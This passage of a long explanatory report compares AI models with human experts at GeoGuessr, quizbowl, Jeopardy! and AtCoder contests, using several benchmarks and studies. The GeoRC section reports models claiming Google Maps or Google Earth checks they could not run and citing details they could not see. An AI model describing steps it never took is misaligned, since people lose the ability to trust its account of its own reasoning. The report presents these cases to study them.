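Nobody gave the other 160 questions to human players, so the results can't be used to compare models with people, but they do show how uneven the models are within what looks like a single pursuit. Half of these questions require a model to name the street, city, state or country it is in. The five best models named the right country in 81.5 to 88.9% of cases but the right street in only 27.3 to 45.5%. The country is easier partly because there are clues to it throughout the landscape, whereas the street name is usually on one sign that the model has to find.

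The other half of the questions are about objects that can't be seen from the starting point. A model might have to walk towards a traffic light and read a shop's name, or count the third-floor patios on the back of an apartment building. No model got more than 35.0% right. When asked to count lanterns, one of the Qwen models left out those it had passed on the way to its final view. Claude Opus 4.6 examined a house with a gabled roof instead of the apartment building it was asked about.

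The researchers classified 865 failures by four of the models. On every task, 60 to 80% of failures involved poor navigation, such as taking a bad route or losing track of what the model had already seen. Only 14 to 35% involved misreading the picture. None of the four models was among the leaders, so stronger models may fail for other reasons.

Skill at locating a scene only weakly predicted skill at finding objects, with a rank correlation of 0.39. With only 23 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide (−0.02 to 0.69), so the true correlation could be close to zero or fairly strong. GPT-5.4 came third at locating the researchers' own scenes but tied for 18th at finding objects, apparently because it stopped exploring too soon. Claude Fable 5 tied for first at finding objects but came 11th on the championship rounds.

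Claude Fable 5's results also show why the correlation may understate how closely the two abilities are related. The model ran out of steps in 15 of the 42 championship rounds, but it beat the finalists' average in the rounds where it scored. It evidently knows a lot about what places look like, and it ranked low mostly because it failed to stop and answer.

### Naming the country

In GeoRC, the model gets one picture and gives one answer, so it can't run out of steps. The 500 scenes come from popular GeoGuessr maps. All three experts wrote explanations for the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves.

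Casapu named the right country 97.3% of the time, Diao 96.7% and Santanam 90.0%. The best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 91.2%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 90.4% and GPT-5 with 88.4%. The four smaller open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, scored between 58.4% and 69.4%.

By this measure the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was about level with Santanam, since a difference of 1.2 percentage points is too small to mean much. It was well behind Casapu, who got the country wrong in 2.7% of scenes. Gemini got it wrong in 8.8%, about three times as often, which is a large difference in a game where the worst mistakes decide most matches.

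The experts sometimes used the game's compass to work out which hemisphere they were in, but the models had no compass. The researchers also gave every model the same prompt, and acknowledge that tailoring the prompt to each model might have raised its score. They conclude that people still lead, but by a small margin that probably depends on how the test is set up.

Naming the right country is also a coarse measure of GeoGuessr skill. Two players who both recognise Brazil may put their pins 2,000 km apart, and a guess that far off scores only about 1,300 points. GeoRC therefore measures how often guesses land in the wrong country, while GeoGuesser Bench also measures precision within a country.

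Google's models performed very differently on the two tests. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the best in GeoRC, but the later Gemini 3.1 Pro was near the bottom on the championship rounds, where it had to decide when to stop exploring. A model that can recognize countries by sight can still be bad at a game that depends on that skill.

### Explaining the answer

Talreja and colleagues were mainly interested in the reasons that models give. They call a list of these reasons a reasoning chain, and measured how closely each model's chains agreed with an expert's.

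A language model acts as the judge. It takes each statement in the model's chain and gives it a score from 0 to 100 for how well the expert's chain supports it. Merely naming the same country earns nothing, and a statement about plants gets no credit if the expert wrote only about roads. The average of these scores is the chain's precision. The judge then does the same in reverse, checking how well the model's chain supports each of the expert's statements, and that average is the recall. A single number, called F1, combines the two:

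F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the Georgia Tech lecture, Hays works through an example in which Gemini 3 and Diao both explain how they recognised a road in Malaysia. Gemini's first statement, that the dense tropical vegetation suggests Southeast Asia, gets 0.75 because Diao also mentions tropical vegetation. Gemini's seven statements average 0.785. Diao's statements, scored against Gemini's, average 0.68, partly because he noticed road lines that Gemini did not mention. The F1 score is 2 × 0.785 × 0.68 / 1.465 = 0.729, or 72.9 out of 100.

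That result is unusually good for a model. The table shows the averages over the whole collection and the share of countries each model named correctly.

| Source of the explanation | F1 | Right country, % |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's explanation, reworded | 97.9 | – |
| Another expert | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4 |
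| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.1 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.4 | 64.4 |
| A language model that never saw the picture | 18.1 | – |
| An expert's explanation of a different scene | 1.9 | – |

Experts' explanations score only 56.7 when compared with one another, because each expert stops after finding enough evidence and they often choose different clues. A model whose explanations were as good as an expert's would therefore score about 57, and the best model scores 13 points lower.

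To find out how much a model could score by bluffing, the researchers gave a language model the country and city but not the picture, and asked it for an explanation. It scored 18.1 by listing things typical of the place. Some small models that saw the pictures scored only a few points more, which suggests they got very little information from the pictures.

The score rewards agreement with an expert's choice of clues, so a model that gave true and useful reasons of a different kind would lose points. The judge does not see the picture, so it can also give credit for a plausible detail that isn't there. However, a judge that could see the picture matched human graders less well. The chosen judge typically differed from the human graders by about 12 points on a single explanation, but its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. It is therefore unreliable for one explanation but much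 better for an average over hundreds.

Different instructions may also explain part of the gap. The experts followed two pages of guidelines on describing a feature, saying where it occurs, and admitting when a clue was weak. The models got a short prompt asking for a detailed explanation. Better instructions might have raised the models' scores somewhat, but they would not have prevented the errors that the researchers found in the explanations.

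Models often treated a clue as proof of one country when several countries share it. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Czech scene in Germany because of a roadside post that it described as the standard German design, while Diao recognized it as one used in Czechia and Slovakia. Llama 3.2 cited a blue sky with white clouds as evidence for the Australian state of Victoria. Models also described things that were not in the picture, an error called hallucination. In a scene from India, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant factory as a particular sugar plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt. Some answers described checks of Google Maps or Google Earth, although the models had no access to either.

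Models also missed small details that the experts relied on, such as snow poles in the distance or the black back of a Brazilian road sign. The researchers suspect that the software loses these details when it converts a picture into a form the model can use. They tested this by shrinking pictures for Gemma 3, a small open-weight model. The model guessed Vermont when it saw a full-size picture of a scene with a stop sign. When it saw the shrunken version, it mistook the sign for a red traffic bollard and guessed the Cotswolds, in England, although a person could still make out the sign.

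### Does recognition come before the reasons?

Hays believes that models recognise a place first and look for evidence afterwards. He told Georgia Tech (2026) that a model recognises Italy "for many reasons", without stating them, and then goes "hunting for evidence to support that". In his lecture, he says more bluntly that the models "vibe guess" more than their explanations suggest.

He begins by observing that when a model hallucinates a detail in a picture, the detail usually fits the correct country. If the model had worked out its answer from the clues it states, invented clues should often have led it to the wrong place. But it is frequently right anyway, so something other than those clues must have produced the answer.

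Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a village in Ukraine and gave some sensible reasons, such as the style of the houses and the concrete poles. It also claimed to read the first letters of the town name Zolotonosha on a bus stop, though it had called the writing there faint and blurry. It added that a Google Maps search confirmed the exact location, but it had no way to search, so that step cannot have helped it reach the right country.

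Claude Opus 4.8 scored well without moving, after seeing less than a third of the scene, which is consistent with quick recognition. But this evidence is indirect, and the experiment with shrunken pictures suggests that specific details sometimes matter. When the picture was shrunk, Gemma 3 read the stop sign differently and also changed its guess. Shrinking the picture blurred everything else too, though, so the stop sign may not have been what changed the guess. A better test would alter only one detail, such as the colour of a road line, and check whether the model's answer changed in line with its stated reasoning.

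Human experts may work in much the same way as the models. Hays says that they can recognise a place too quickly for it to count as detective work, and that their written explanations may also be rationalisations. If he is right, they differ from the models mainly in how good their reasons are. A sceptic can check whether Malaysia really uses the number plate and chevrons in Casapu's Malaysian scene, but can't check letters that are too blurred to read.

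Accurate explanations matter more outside the game. Investigators who use a photograph to establish where something happened need evidence that other people can verify, so a correct location with invented reasons is of limited use to them. Explanations also help people learn. Casapu says that writing out his reasons for GeoRC made his practice more methodical before the 2025 championship.

The gap between models' accuracy and the quality of their explanations has not obviously narrowed as models have improved. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations scored slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and GPT-5's scored slightly lower than GPT-4.1's, although GPT-5 was much better at naming the country. GeoRC tested no models released after 2025, so later ones may have changed this.

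### How many players can still beat the best models?

In July 2026, Casapu told Georgia Tech that perhaps only a handful of players could still outperform some of the top models, and that soon there might be none. He expects consistency to be the deciding factor, because even the best players make occasional mistakes and a well-trained model might not.

GeoGuesser Bench supports Casapu's estimate of the models' level better than his expectation that they will avoid inconsistency, which has been their weakness so far. Half of Claude Opus 4.8's guesses in the championship rounds scored 4,923 points or more, meaning they were within about 23 km of the true location, but a minority of bad or missing guesses pulled its average down to 4,352.

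This also helps to explain why some researchers have already declared models better than the experts. They usually compare median errors, and the median, the middle value when the errors are ranked, is unaffected by how bad the worst guesses are. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) tested several models on 6,000 photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, without tools or hidden location data. The median error was 37 km for Claude Mythos Preview, 47 km for Claude Mythos 5 and 181 km for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic compared these with median errors of 151 km for Champion Division players and 174 km for the Master Division, taken from an earlier study of a specialist system, PIGEON. Anthropic concluded that the best models were approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs.

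Memorization is unlikely to explain the results, because Anthropic found a similar pattern with photographs newer than the models' training data. But no person tried the Flickr photographs. The human figures, which Anthropic calls a proxy, come from players using Street View, where they could turn and move. Nobody knows whether those players would find the Flickr photographs easier or harder.

In one example, Claude Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were distracted by a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet chose Wellington, and Opus chose Melbourne, in Australia. Anthropic attributes the stronger models' improvement to better vision and wider knowledge of the world.

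An earlier claim of this kind also relied on human scores from the PIGEON study. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let models turn the camera in Street View and guess again after each new view. After three guesses, their best agent had a lower median error than the Champion Division players in the PIGEON study, and the researchers wrote that it had surpassed experts. The only people they tested on their own pictures were eight volunteers, including the researchers, with little or no experience of the game. The volunteers' median error on single pictures was 3,737 km, against 183 km for OpenAI's o1. More than a year later, much stronger models still trailed the finalists in GeoGuesser Bench, which tested people and models on the same locations.

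Jay and colleagues also found that the volunteers' errors and GPT-4o's were only weakly correlated (about 0.2), so the pictures that were hard for people were often not the ones that were hard for the model. If the same is true of experts, a player and a model working together could beat either alone. Talreja and colleagues suggest that such a partnership may be the best way to locate photographs.

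Another test, Epoch AI's *GeoBench*, ranks models against one another on five GeoGuessr community maps, including an urban map, a rural one and one of user-uploaded photographs. This variety is useful because a model that relies on shop signs might do well in cities and badly in the countryside. For each picture, a model has to give the coordinates and the country. Most models saw about 100 pictures from each map, but some of the more expensive ones saw as few as 20. That reduction more than doubles the random error in an average score, so a small lead for an expensive model may be due to chance.

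None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later in 2026. They also didn't use rounds from the latest world championship, in Berlin. The finalists in GeoGuesser Bench played in 2023 and 2024, and both the models and the players may have improved since then.

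## Can AI beat champions at quizbowl and trivia?

Models lost many points in the GeoGuessr tests because they failed to decide when to answer. Half of quizbowl, an academic trivia game for teams, also requires players to make that decision. General-purpose models can now answer more questions than most experienced players, and the latest ones can probably answer more than champions. There is less evidence that they can beat champions under quizbowl rules, because researchers have only reported live matches with older models, which interrupted with wrong answers more often than good players did.

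### How a quizbowl question works

A quizbowl match alternates between tossups, which any player may answer, and bonuses, which go to the team that got the tossup right. A tossup is a paragraph of clues to a single answer, with the clues ordered from obscure to obvious. A moderator reads it aloud, and players can interrupt with a buzzer to answer.

*Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), a feature in the University of Maryland's magazine, gives an example question. It begins with a book by an economist who needed almost a year to license a small garment workshop, then mentions his argument that the assets of the poor are "dead capital". The third clue is his 1986 book *The Other Path*, which proposed property rights as a way to fight terrorism and whose title plays on the name of a militant group. The last sentence names another of his books, *The Mystery of Capital*, and asks for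 the Peruvian economist who shares his name with a conquistador. A student of development economics might buzz at the garment workshop, while someone who has heard of Hernando de Soto only as an explorer has to wait for the last sentence.

A correct answer to a tossup earns 10 points and a three-part bonus worth up to 30 more. A wrong interruption loses 5 points and bars the team from answering again. On tossup points alone, a guess breaks even if it has a one-in-three chance of being right, since 10 × 1/3 − 5 × 2/3 = 0. A player who is 50% sure can expect 2.5 points from buzzing now, or 8.5 from buzzing after the next clue if it would make them 90% sure. Counting only their own team's points on the tossup, they should wait unless the other team has more than about a 70% chance of answering first.

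To decide when to buzz, quizbowl players have to judge how likely they are to be right. Calibration is how closely an answerer's confidence matches their accuracy. The television quiz *Jeopardy!* tests calibration less, because contestants can't buzz until the host has read the whole clue.

### QANTA's matches

In 2011 IBM's Watson, a specialist system, beat the *Jeopardy!* champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Jordan Boyd-Graber, a computer scientist at Maryland who had played quizbowl since high school, then began work on QANTA, short for "Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity". In 2015 QANTA beat Jennings in a demonstration match at the University of Washington. Jennings had attributed some of Watson's success to its speed on the buzzer, and he said of QANTA, "It's legit faster than me, as well as knowing more stuff."

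According to Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, QANTA has come out ahead of people over more than a dozen matches. The project's own history, QANTA's *Competitions*, also lists defeats. Human teams won a tournament against several computer teams at the end of 2018. In May 2019, four *Jeopardy!* champions beat a computer by 190 points to 160. That 30-point margin is less than the 40 points a team can earn on one tossup and its bonus. Roger Craig, one of the four, thought his team would have won about 60% of rematches. He recalled that the computer was good at plain facts but sometimes failed on "squishy questions" that needed lateral thinking.

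Carroll calls the system that lost in 2019 QANTA. According to the project's history, undergraduates built it and it was less powerful than the other systems on the list, so its defeat probably understates what the best quizbowl programs of the time could do.

All these systems were specialized. QANTA learned from large bodies of text such as Wikipedia, but its designers built it to answer trivia questions. The win over Jennings and the loss in 2019 are weak evidence of how models like Claude or GPT would do. In 2021, students in one of Boyd-Graber's classes used a GPT-based system to play against trivia experts. Teams in his recent competitions have mostly built on general-purpose models, adding software that decides when to buzz.

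Carroll reports that the system more recently answered 70% of a set of quizbowl questions correctly, while humans answered about 55%. Boyd-Graber concludes that computers are now more accurate than people who are good at the game. Carroll does not name the study or say how strong its players were, so it is unclear how champions would have done.

### Do models know when they are right?

A model that knows more answers can still lose by buzzing at the wrong time. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) has evidence on this from 93 live matches, 55 of them between a human team and a model. The 17 human teams were made up of experienced players, and those who answered a survey had played for an average of five and a half years. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7B, all well behind today's best.

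The answer to one tossup was Van Gogh's self-portraits. The first clue described an artist who used genetic samples from a man's great-great-grandnephew to clone something missing from one of the works. The next described a Japanese print on a yellow wall behind a man in a fur-brimmed hat. GPT-4o interrupted there with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points. The human team waited until the last sentence, which mentions a Dutch artist, and earned 10.

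The researchers also recorded what each side would have guessed after every clue, whether or not it would have buzzed. By that measure, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more accurate than three quarters of the players for most of a typical question. Yet even those players usually had a better balance of correct to incorrect buzzes. When they had the right answer, people were more than 50% likely to buzz on most questions, while models were less than 45% likely. Models were also generally more likely than people to buzz when wrong. One player said that the models "obviously knew a lot, but were quite bad at gauging how ...".

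In summary, Sung and colleagues say that humans are less accurate than models but better calibrated. But they judged the top quarter of human teams both more accurate and better calibrated, and those teams' rate of correct buzzes was more than twice the best model's.

To compare models in more detail, the researchers devised CalScore, which penalises a model most heavily for being confidently wrong while people are still unsure. For one question, it is

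CalScore = 1 − r(average over all clues of (1 − h) · g · c)

Here h is the proportion of human teams that have answered correctly by a given clue, g is 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, and c is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1. The function r converts the average from a scale of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 1. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a question has two clues. After the first, no team has answered and the model is 80% confident in a wrong guess, which gives 1 × −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. After the second, half the teams have answered and the model is 60% confident in the right answer, which gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.3. The average is −0.25, which r converts to 0.37, so the CalScore is 0.63. When the models stated their confidence in words, GPT-4 averaged 0.59 and GPT-4o 0.60.

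CalScore is a flawed measure of calibration. A model that reported zero confidence in every answer would score 0.50, better than both. A model that is right 70% of the time would improve its score by claiming to be 100% sure instead of 70%. CalScore therefore rewards accuracy and high stated confidence as well as calibration. Expected calibration error, a standard measure, avoids the second problem. By that measure, the typical gap between GPT-4o's stated confidence and its accuracy was 22 percentage points. People did not state their confidence as a number, so only the buzzes allow a direct comparison with them.

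### Questions written to defeat machines

The questions in those matches were unusually hard for models. As the question writers worked, they could see GPT-3.5's guess after each sentence and how confident it was, and they revised the clues until its guesses stayed wrong for almost the whole question. For a question whose answer was "three", a draft clue mentioned the number of characters in the name of a Chinese classic. GPT-3.5 answered correctly, so an editor changed the opening to describe a short-story character who obsessively reads a book with that number in its title.

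The researchers encouraged clues that drew confident wrong answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same developer and probably share some of its weaknesses, so the matches may exaggerate how overconfident they are on ordinary questions. The researchers had also used earlier matches with ordinary questions to set how confident a model had to be before it buzzed. A higher threshold would have prevented some wrong buzzes, but also some correct ones.

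Question writers have several ways to trap a model. One question mentioned Alice Walker's trip to Eatonville to write about the author Zora Neale Hurston, and GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston" when the answer was Walker. In 2025, a question described rhythms and themes from Clara Schumann's works, and AI systems confidently named Liszt or Chopin, according to QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*. Boyd-Graber's students sometimes ask about events too recent for the training data, such as the title of a book published the week before. Those questions work because the model's knowledge is out of date, and a model with web search could answer them.

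Models make some errors that a person would be unlikely to make. When the correct answer was the treatise *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe".

Questions written to defeat AI become less effective as models improve. In 2018 QANTA's organisers invited people to write questions that its system could not answer, then used them in matches against a stronger system, OUSIA. GPT-4 could later answer 80% of a set of machine-defeating questions from 2019 after 60% of the clues. On the GRACE questions, it answered 31% at the same point and 52% after all the clues. A human win on questions like these shows that a skilled writer can find weaknesses in models. It is poor evidence of how models would do in an ordinary tournament, where the writers aren't trying to trip up one side.

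### Humans and models on the same team

In June 2025 Boyd-Graber's group ran two tournaments in which people and AI played together. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results from 23 players and 16 AI agents. The players' competitive experience ranged from one year to more than seven, and several had appeared on national game shows. Outside entrants built the agents over four weeks from general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some agents used a single prompt, while others called a model up to four times before answering.

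Each team had up to three people and drafted two agents, which it knew only by nickname. Both people and agents could buzz on tossups. People were wrong in 20.0% of their buzzes and agents in 29.4%, so the difference that Sung and colleagues had found persisted with somewhat newer models. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The answer was Christ, and its teammates asked to mute it for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents, which stopped them from buzzing, than they would have by leaving them on.

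On bonuses, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw both agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations before making a final choice. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an agent picked at random from the team's two was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% the team would have scored by always picking the better of the two agents' answers.

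Cooperation helped a lot, although the agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, and the strongest were almost as accurate alone as the average team. The questions came in themed sets that targeted known weaknesses of either people or machines, which makes a partnership look more useful than it would be on questions that people and machines both find easy or both find hard.

The agents' confidence scores were little help to their teammates. Teams chose correctly 52.3% of the time when they went by those scores, compared with 92.4% when they relied on their own knowledge of the subject. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in only 1.7% of cases. But when one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, teams failed to take the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

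### The 2026 multimodal tournament

The organisers added photographs, maps, artworks and diagrams to the clues for the June 2026 event. According to *QANTA 2026*, an announcement from TRAILS, one of the sponsors, the event would test whether people and AI can "reason across modalities together". QANTA does not appear to have published the results of the matches involving people, but it has published scores for the computer systems, based on comparing their buzzes with recorded human ones.

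*Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the system with the best overall score. It used GPT-4.1-mini for tossups and GPT-4.1 for bonuses, neither of which was a leading model by 2026. To avoid rash answers, it buzzed only when the model's reported confidence was at least 90%. The system also instructed the model not to raise its confidence because of an isolated number or equation, because doing so had caused many early mistakes.

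The system buzzed on 94.2% of tossups, and 72.5% of those buzzes were correct. If the model's stated confidence had been accurate, at least 90% would have been correct, so the model was overconfident despite a design meant to prevent it.

A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost half a point, but a buzz counted only if it came before the human's. Without human competition, those percentages would give an average of about 0.55 points per question. The system averaged 0.238, so the people in the recordings must often have answered first. Das and Provath also report a "win rate" of 71.1%, which they define as the share of questions on which the system beat the average score of the other entrants. QANTA uses the same term for contests with human players, but the system cannot have beaten people on 71.1% of tossups, because it answered only 68% correctly.

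QANTA produced the bonus scores without people, using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate the human teammate. It measured how much each system's advice improved GPT-4o-mini's answers.

### Which questions does each side miss?

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between kinds of question. The 2024 study by Gor and colleagues, which drew on the logs of a quizbowl website, separated them with a method called CAIMIRA. It builds on item response theory, which the designers of educational tests use to estimate people's skill and questions' difficulty together. In its simplest form,

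probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

where s is the player's skill and d is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%, and if skill is one unit higher, it is 73%. The formula has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the question taking the place of the opponent.

CAIMIRA gives each player five skill numbers, whereas a single number would imply that whoever is better at history is also better at science. Each question has five difficulties, along with five weights that add up to 1 and set how much each skill matters. Suppose a person's skill is 1.5 units above the difficulty of a question's indirect clues but 0.5 below that of its history, and a model has the opposite profile. If indirect clues have 80% of the weight and history has the other 20%, the person's advantage is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, which gives a 75% chance of a correct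 answer. The model's chance is about 48%. If history has 80% of the weight instead, the two chances swap.

The researchers fitted this model to more than 300,000 responses from people and about 70 AI systems, then named the five skills based on the questions that drew on each. People did best on "abductive recall", where a question describes a story or character without naming anything and the player has to work out what it is about. Large models such as GPT-4 Turbo did best on history and events, where a question might ask who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular castle. Both groups were good at scientific facts. The other two skills were recalling the works and deeds of famous people and answering questions with complicated sentences.

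The human advantage on indirect clues was smaller than it looks. Most people had answered too few questions to analyse alone, so the researchers combined many of them into groups of up to 15 and used each group's majority answer. GPT-4 Turbo roughly matched individual players on these questions. The questions had also been public since 2011, so the models may have seen them in training.

A Japanese study, *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025), found other differences. It used 3,968 questions from a quiz app that records how often its users answer correctly. The researchers gave GPT-4o either the whole question or only the beginning, to imitate an early buzz. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

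| Type of answer | GPT-4o, whole question | GPT-4o, first quarter of the question | App users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has its own Wikipedia article | 96.6 | 47.0 | 41.9 |
| Redirects to another Wikipedia article | 92.2 | 42.6 | 41.1 |
| Has no Wikipedia entry | 87.3 | 26.3 | 40.5 |
| Is a number | 92.2 | 18.4 | 39.7 |
| All questions | 95.0 | 44.2 | 41.6 |

People did about equally well with or without a Wikipedia entry, but GPT-4o made nearly four times as many errors without one. It also had more trouble with numerical answers, which often require counting something, such as the US states with a coastline. It missed some questions that people found easy. When asked for a portable light whose name comes from the Greek for "torch", it often said "torch", while 67% of people correctly said "lantern".

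The overall gap of 53 percentage points does not show that GPT-4o would beat a champion. Nobody knows how skilled the app's users were, and they were racing to buzz, so many answered before seeing the whole question. Even so, GPT-4o reached 76.0% with half of the text, which suggests it would do well in a race to buzz against ordinary players.

### Forty-one years of *Jeopardy!*

The largest test of trivia knowledge covers every season of *Jeopardy!* from 1984 to 2025. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, on 529,939 clues. The model had to answer every clue and got 67.0% right. The researchers estimate that the automatic marking rejected another 3 to 5% of answers that were correct but worded differently.

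The model did only slightly worse on high-value clues (64%) than on low-value ones (71%), although the show's writers set the values by how hard they expect the clues to be for people. It did best on science (88%) and places (87%) and worst on wordplay (58%), such as anagrams and hidden words. On the final clue of each game, which usually needs the most lateral thinking, it scored 48%. Craig noticed much the same weakness in the very different system he played in 2019.

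To check whether the model was just repeating clues from its training data, the researchers looked separately at 8,950 clues that aired from 2025 onwards, after the training data ended. Accuracy on these clues fell only to 65%, so the model did not depend much on having seen a clue before, although most new clues still ask about old facts.

Noever and McKee also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on two random samples of 300 clues. It got 96% right on the general sample and 95% on the clues from 2025 onwards, a difference that could easily be chance with samples of that size. The second score is also weaker evidence than that of the smaller model, Qwen2.5, because the researchers chose the dividing date to suit Qwen2.5. Claude Opus 4.8 is much newer, and its training data may include those clues.

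No human answered the same clues as Claude Opus 4.8, but Watson's 2011 contest allows a rough comparison. Watson could answer 75.4% of all the clues in that contest, and it was right on 94.1% of those it was confident enough to attempt. With a fast buzzer, that was enough to beat two of the best players in the show's history. Claude Opus 4.8 was about as accurate across all its clues as Watson was on the ones it attempted. It would probably beat the same champions if it could respond as quickly, though the researchers did not stage a match.

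## How does AI do in programming contests and in amateurs' long technical projects?

Programmers have competed against AI in public several times since 2025, mostly on AtCoder, a Japanese competitive programming website. In May 2025, an AI entry came 21st among about 1,000 people in one of the site's regular contests. In 2026, an OpenAI system beat every finalist at AtCoder's world championship.

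### Right answers and better answers

AtCoder holds its championship, the World Tour Finals, in Tokyo every year. The finals have an algorithm division and a heuristic division, which reward different skills.

In an algorithm problem, the contestant's program must compute the exact answer within a time limit, so the hard part is usually finding a fast enough method. For example, to check whether any two numbers in a list of a million add up to a given total, a program could try every pair, which takes about 500 billion additions. A program that sorts the list first needs only tens of millions of steps. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, contestants find out during the contest whether a program has passed, and they earn points only for problems they solve. Penalty time breaks ties.

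A heuristic problem has no known best answer. In an example from Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, contestants had to choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan the shortest route for them. There are roughly 10^200 possible plans, too many for any computer to check. Each program earns a score for the quality of its plans, and a better score is almost always possible.

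Many contestants use a method called simulated annealing. The program starts with some plan and makes a small random change, such as swapping two stops. It keeps the change if the plan improves. If the plan gets worse, it keeps the change with probability

e^(−d/T)

where d is how much worse the plan is, and T is a "temperature" that the program lowers as time runs out. A change that adds 10 km has a 37% chance of surviving when T is 10, but less than 1% when T is 2. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the program escape from plans that no small change can improve. The contestant's skill lies in choosing which changes to try and in making the program fast enough to try millions of them.

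### ALE-Agent and the 2025 final

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built ALE-Agent for heuristic contests and entered it under the same rules as everyone else. It came 154th in one contest and 21st in another, held on 18 May 2025. ALE-Agent used a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in a specialised harness that gave the model notes on common contest techniques and had it generate hundreds or thousands of candidate programs. Sakana AI estimates that in four hours a person revises a program at most a dozen times, while an AI system can revise one about 100 times.

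The harness made a large difference. Sakana AI and AtCoder also built ALE-Bench, a test based on 40 past heuristic contests. Epoch AI explains that it gives each program an Elo-like score based on where it would have ranked among the human entrants. Leading models that only kept revising their own programs for four hours placed around the middle of the human field, while ALE-Agent placed in the top 6.8%. ALE-Agent still sometimes failed to fix bugs or kept refining code that barely affected the score. It also struggled in two-week contests and on problems where simulated annealing was a poor fit.

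OpenAI entered a stronger system in the ten-hour heuristic final of July 2025. The model worked without human help and led for most of the contest, but finished second after Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho who once worked at OpenAI, overtook it. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, a margin of about 9.5%.

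The percentage is hard to interpret because the points measure the quality of solutions to that one problem. On a different problem, the same difference in skill might produce a margin of 1% or 50%. The ranking is more informative because it shows that one person in a field of the world's best could still beat the model. According to heise's *AI loses in coding duel*, Dębiak had hardly slept during three days of competitions, a handicap the model did not share.

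heise also reports that all contestants used identical hardware from AtCoder and had to wait five minutes between submissions. This presumably did not limit the computing behind the model, since models of that kind run in data centres.

It is unclear how general OpenAI's entry was. heise calls it a specially adapted model comparable to o3. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* notes that OpenAI, which sponsored the event, did not say which model it used. The result is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI could build in mid-2025 but weaker evidence of what the models it was selling could do.

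### A win for $1,300

On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour contest with 804 human participants. The problem concerned machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. Contestants' programs had to decide what to upgrade at each of 500 steps. Early upgrades to the machines that build other machines yield more apples later, much like compound interest, but continuing those upgrades for too long leaves no time to collect the apples.

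By then, ALE-Agent used two general-purpose models. Sakana AI counted 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 a minute, and put the total cost at about $1,300. The agent submitted nothing for two hours, then immediately took first place. It was briefly in a close race with yosupo, the eventual runner-up, before pulling ahead for good.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected people to have the advantage because he thought a high score would require insight gained from experiments, which language models tend to lack. After reading the agent's logs, he still thought that people were better at this kind of insight, and that the agent had won through an overwhelming amount of trial and error. It found a form of simulated annealing that he had not anticipated, which rebuilt large parts of a plan at once.

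Sakana AI presents this as the discovery of a novel algorithm. The agent went beyond what the organisers had expected, and the contest's supervisor, Yoichi Iwata, was also impressed. But he pointed out that yosupo, a human contestant, had used large changes of the same general kind in the same four hours. Iwata thought ALE-Agent probably had the advantage because its changes were more varied.

One win is also weak evidence of consistency. ALE-Agent's rating across all its contests was 2,592, which would rank it 66th among active users. A player at that level might occasionally win when the problem suits them. The contest ALE-Agent won was short and rewarded simulated annealing, which suited the agent.

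### The finals of 2026

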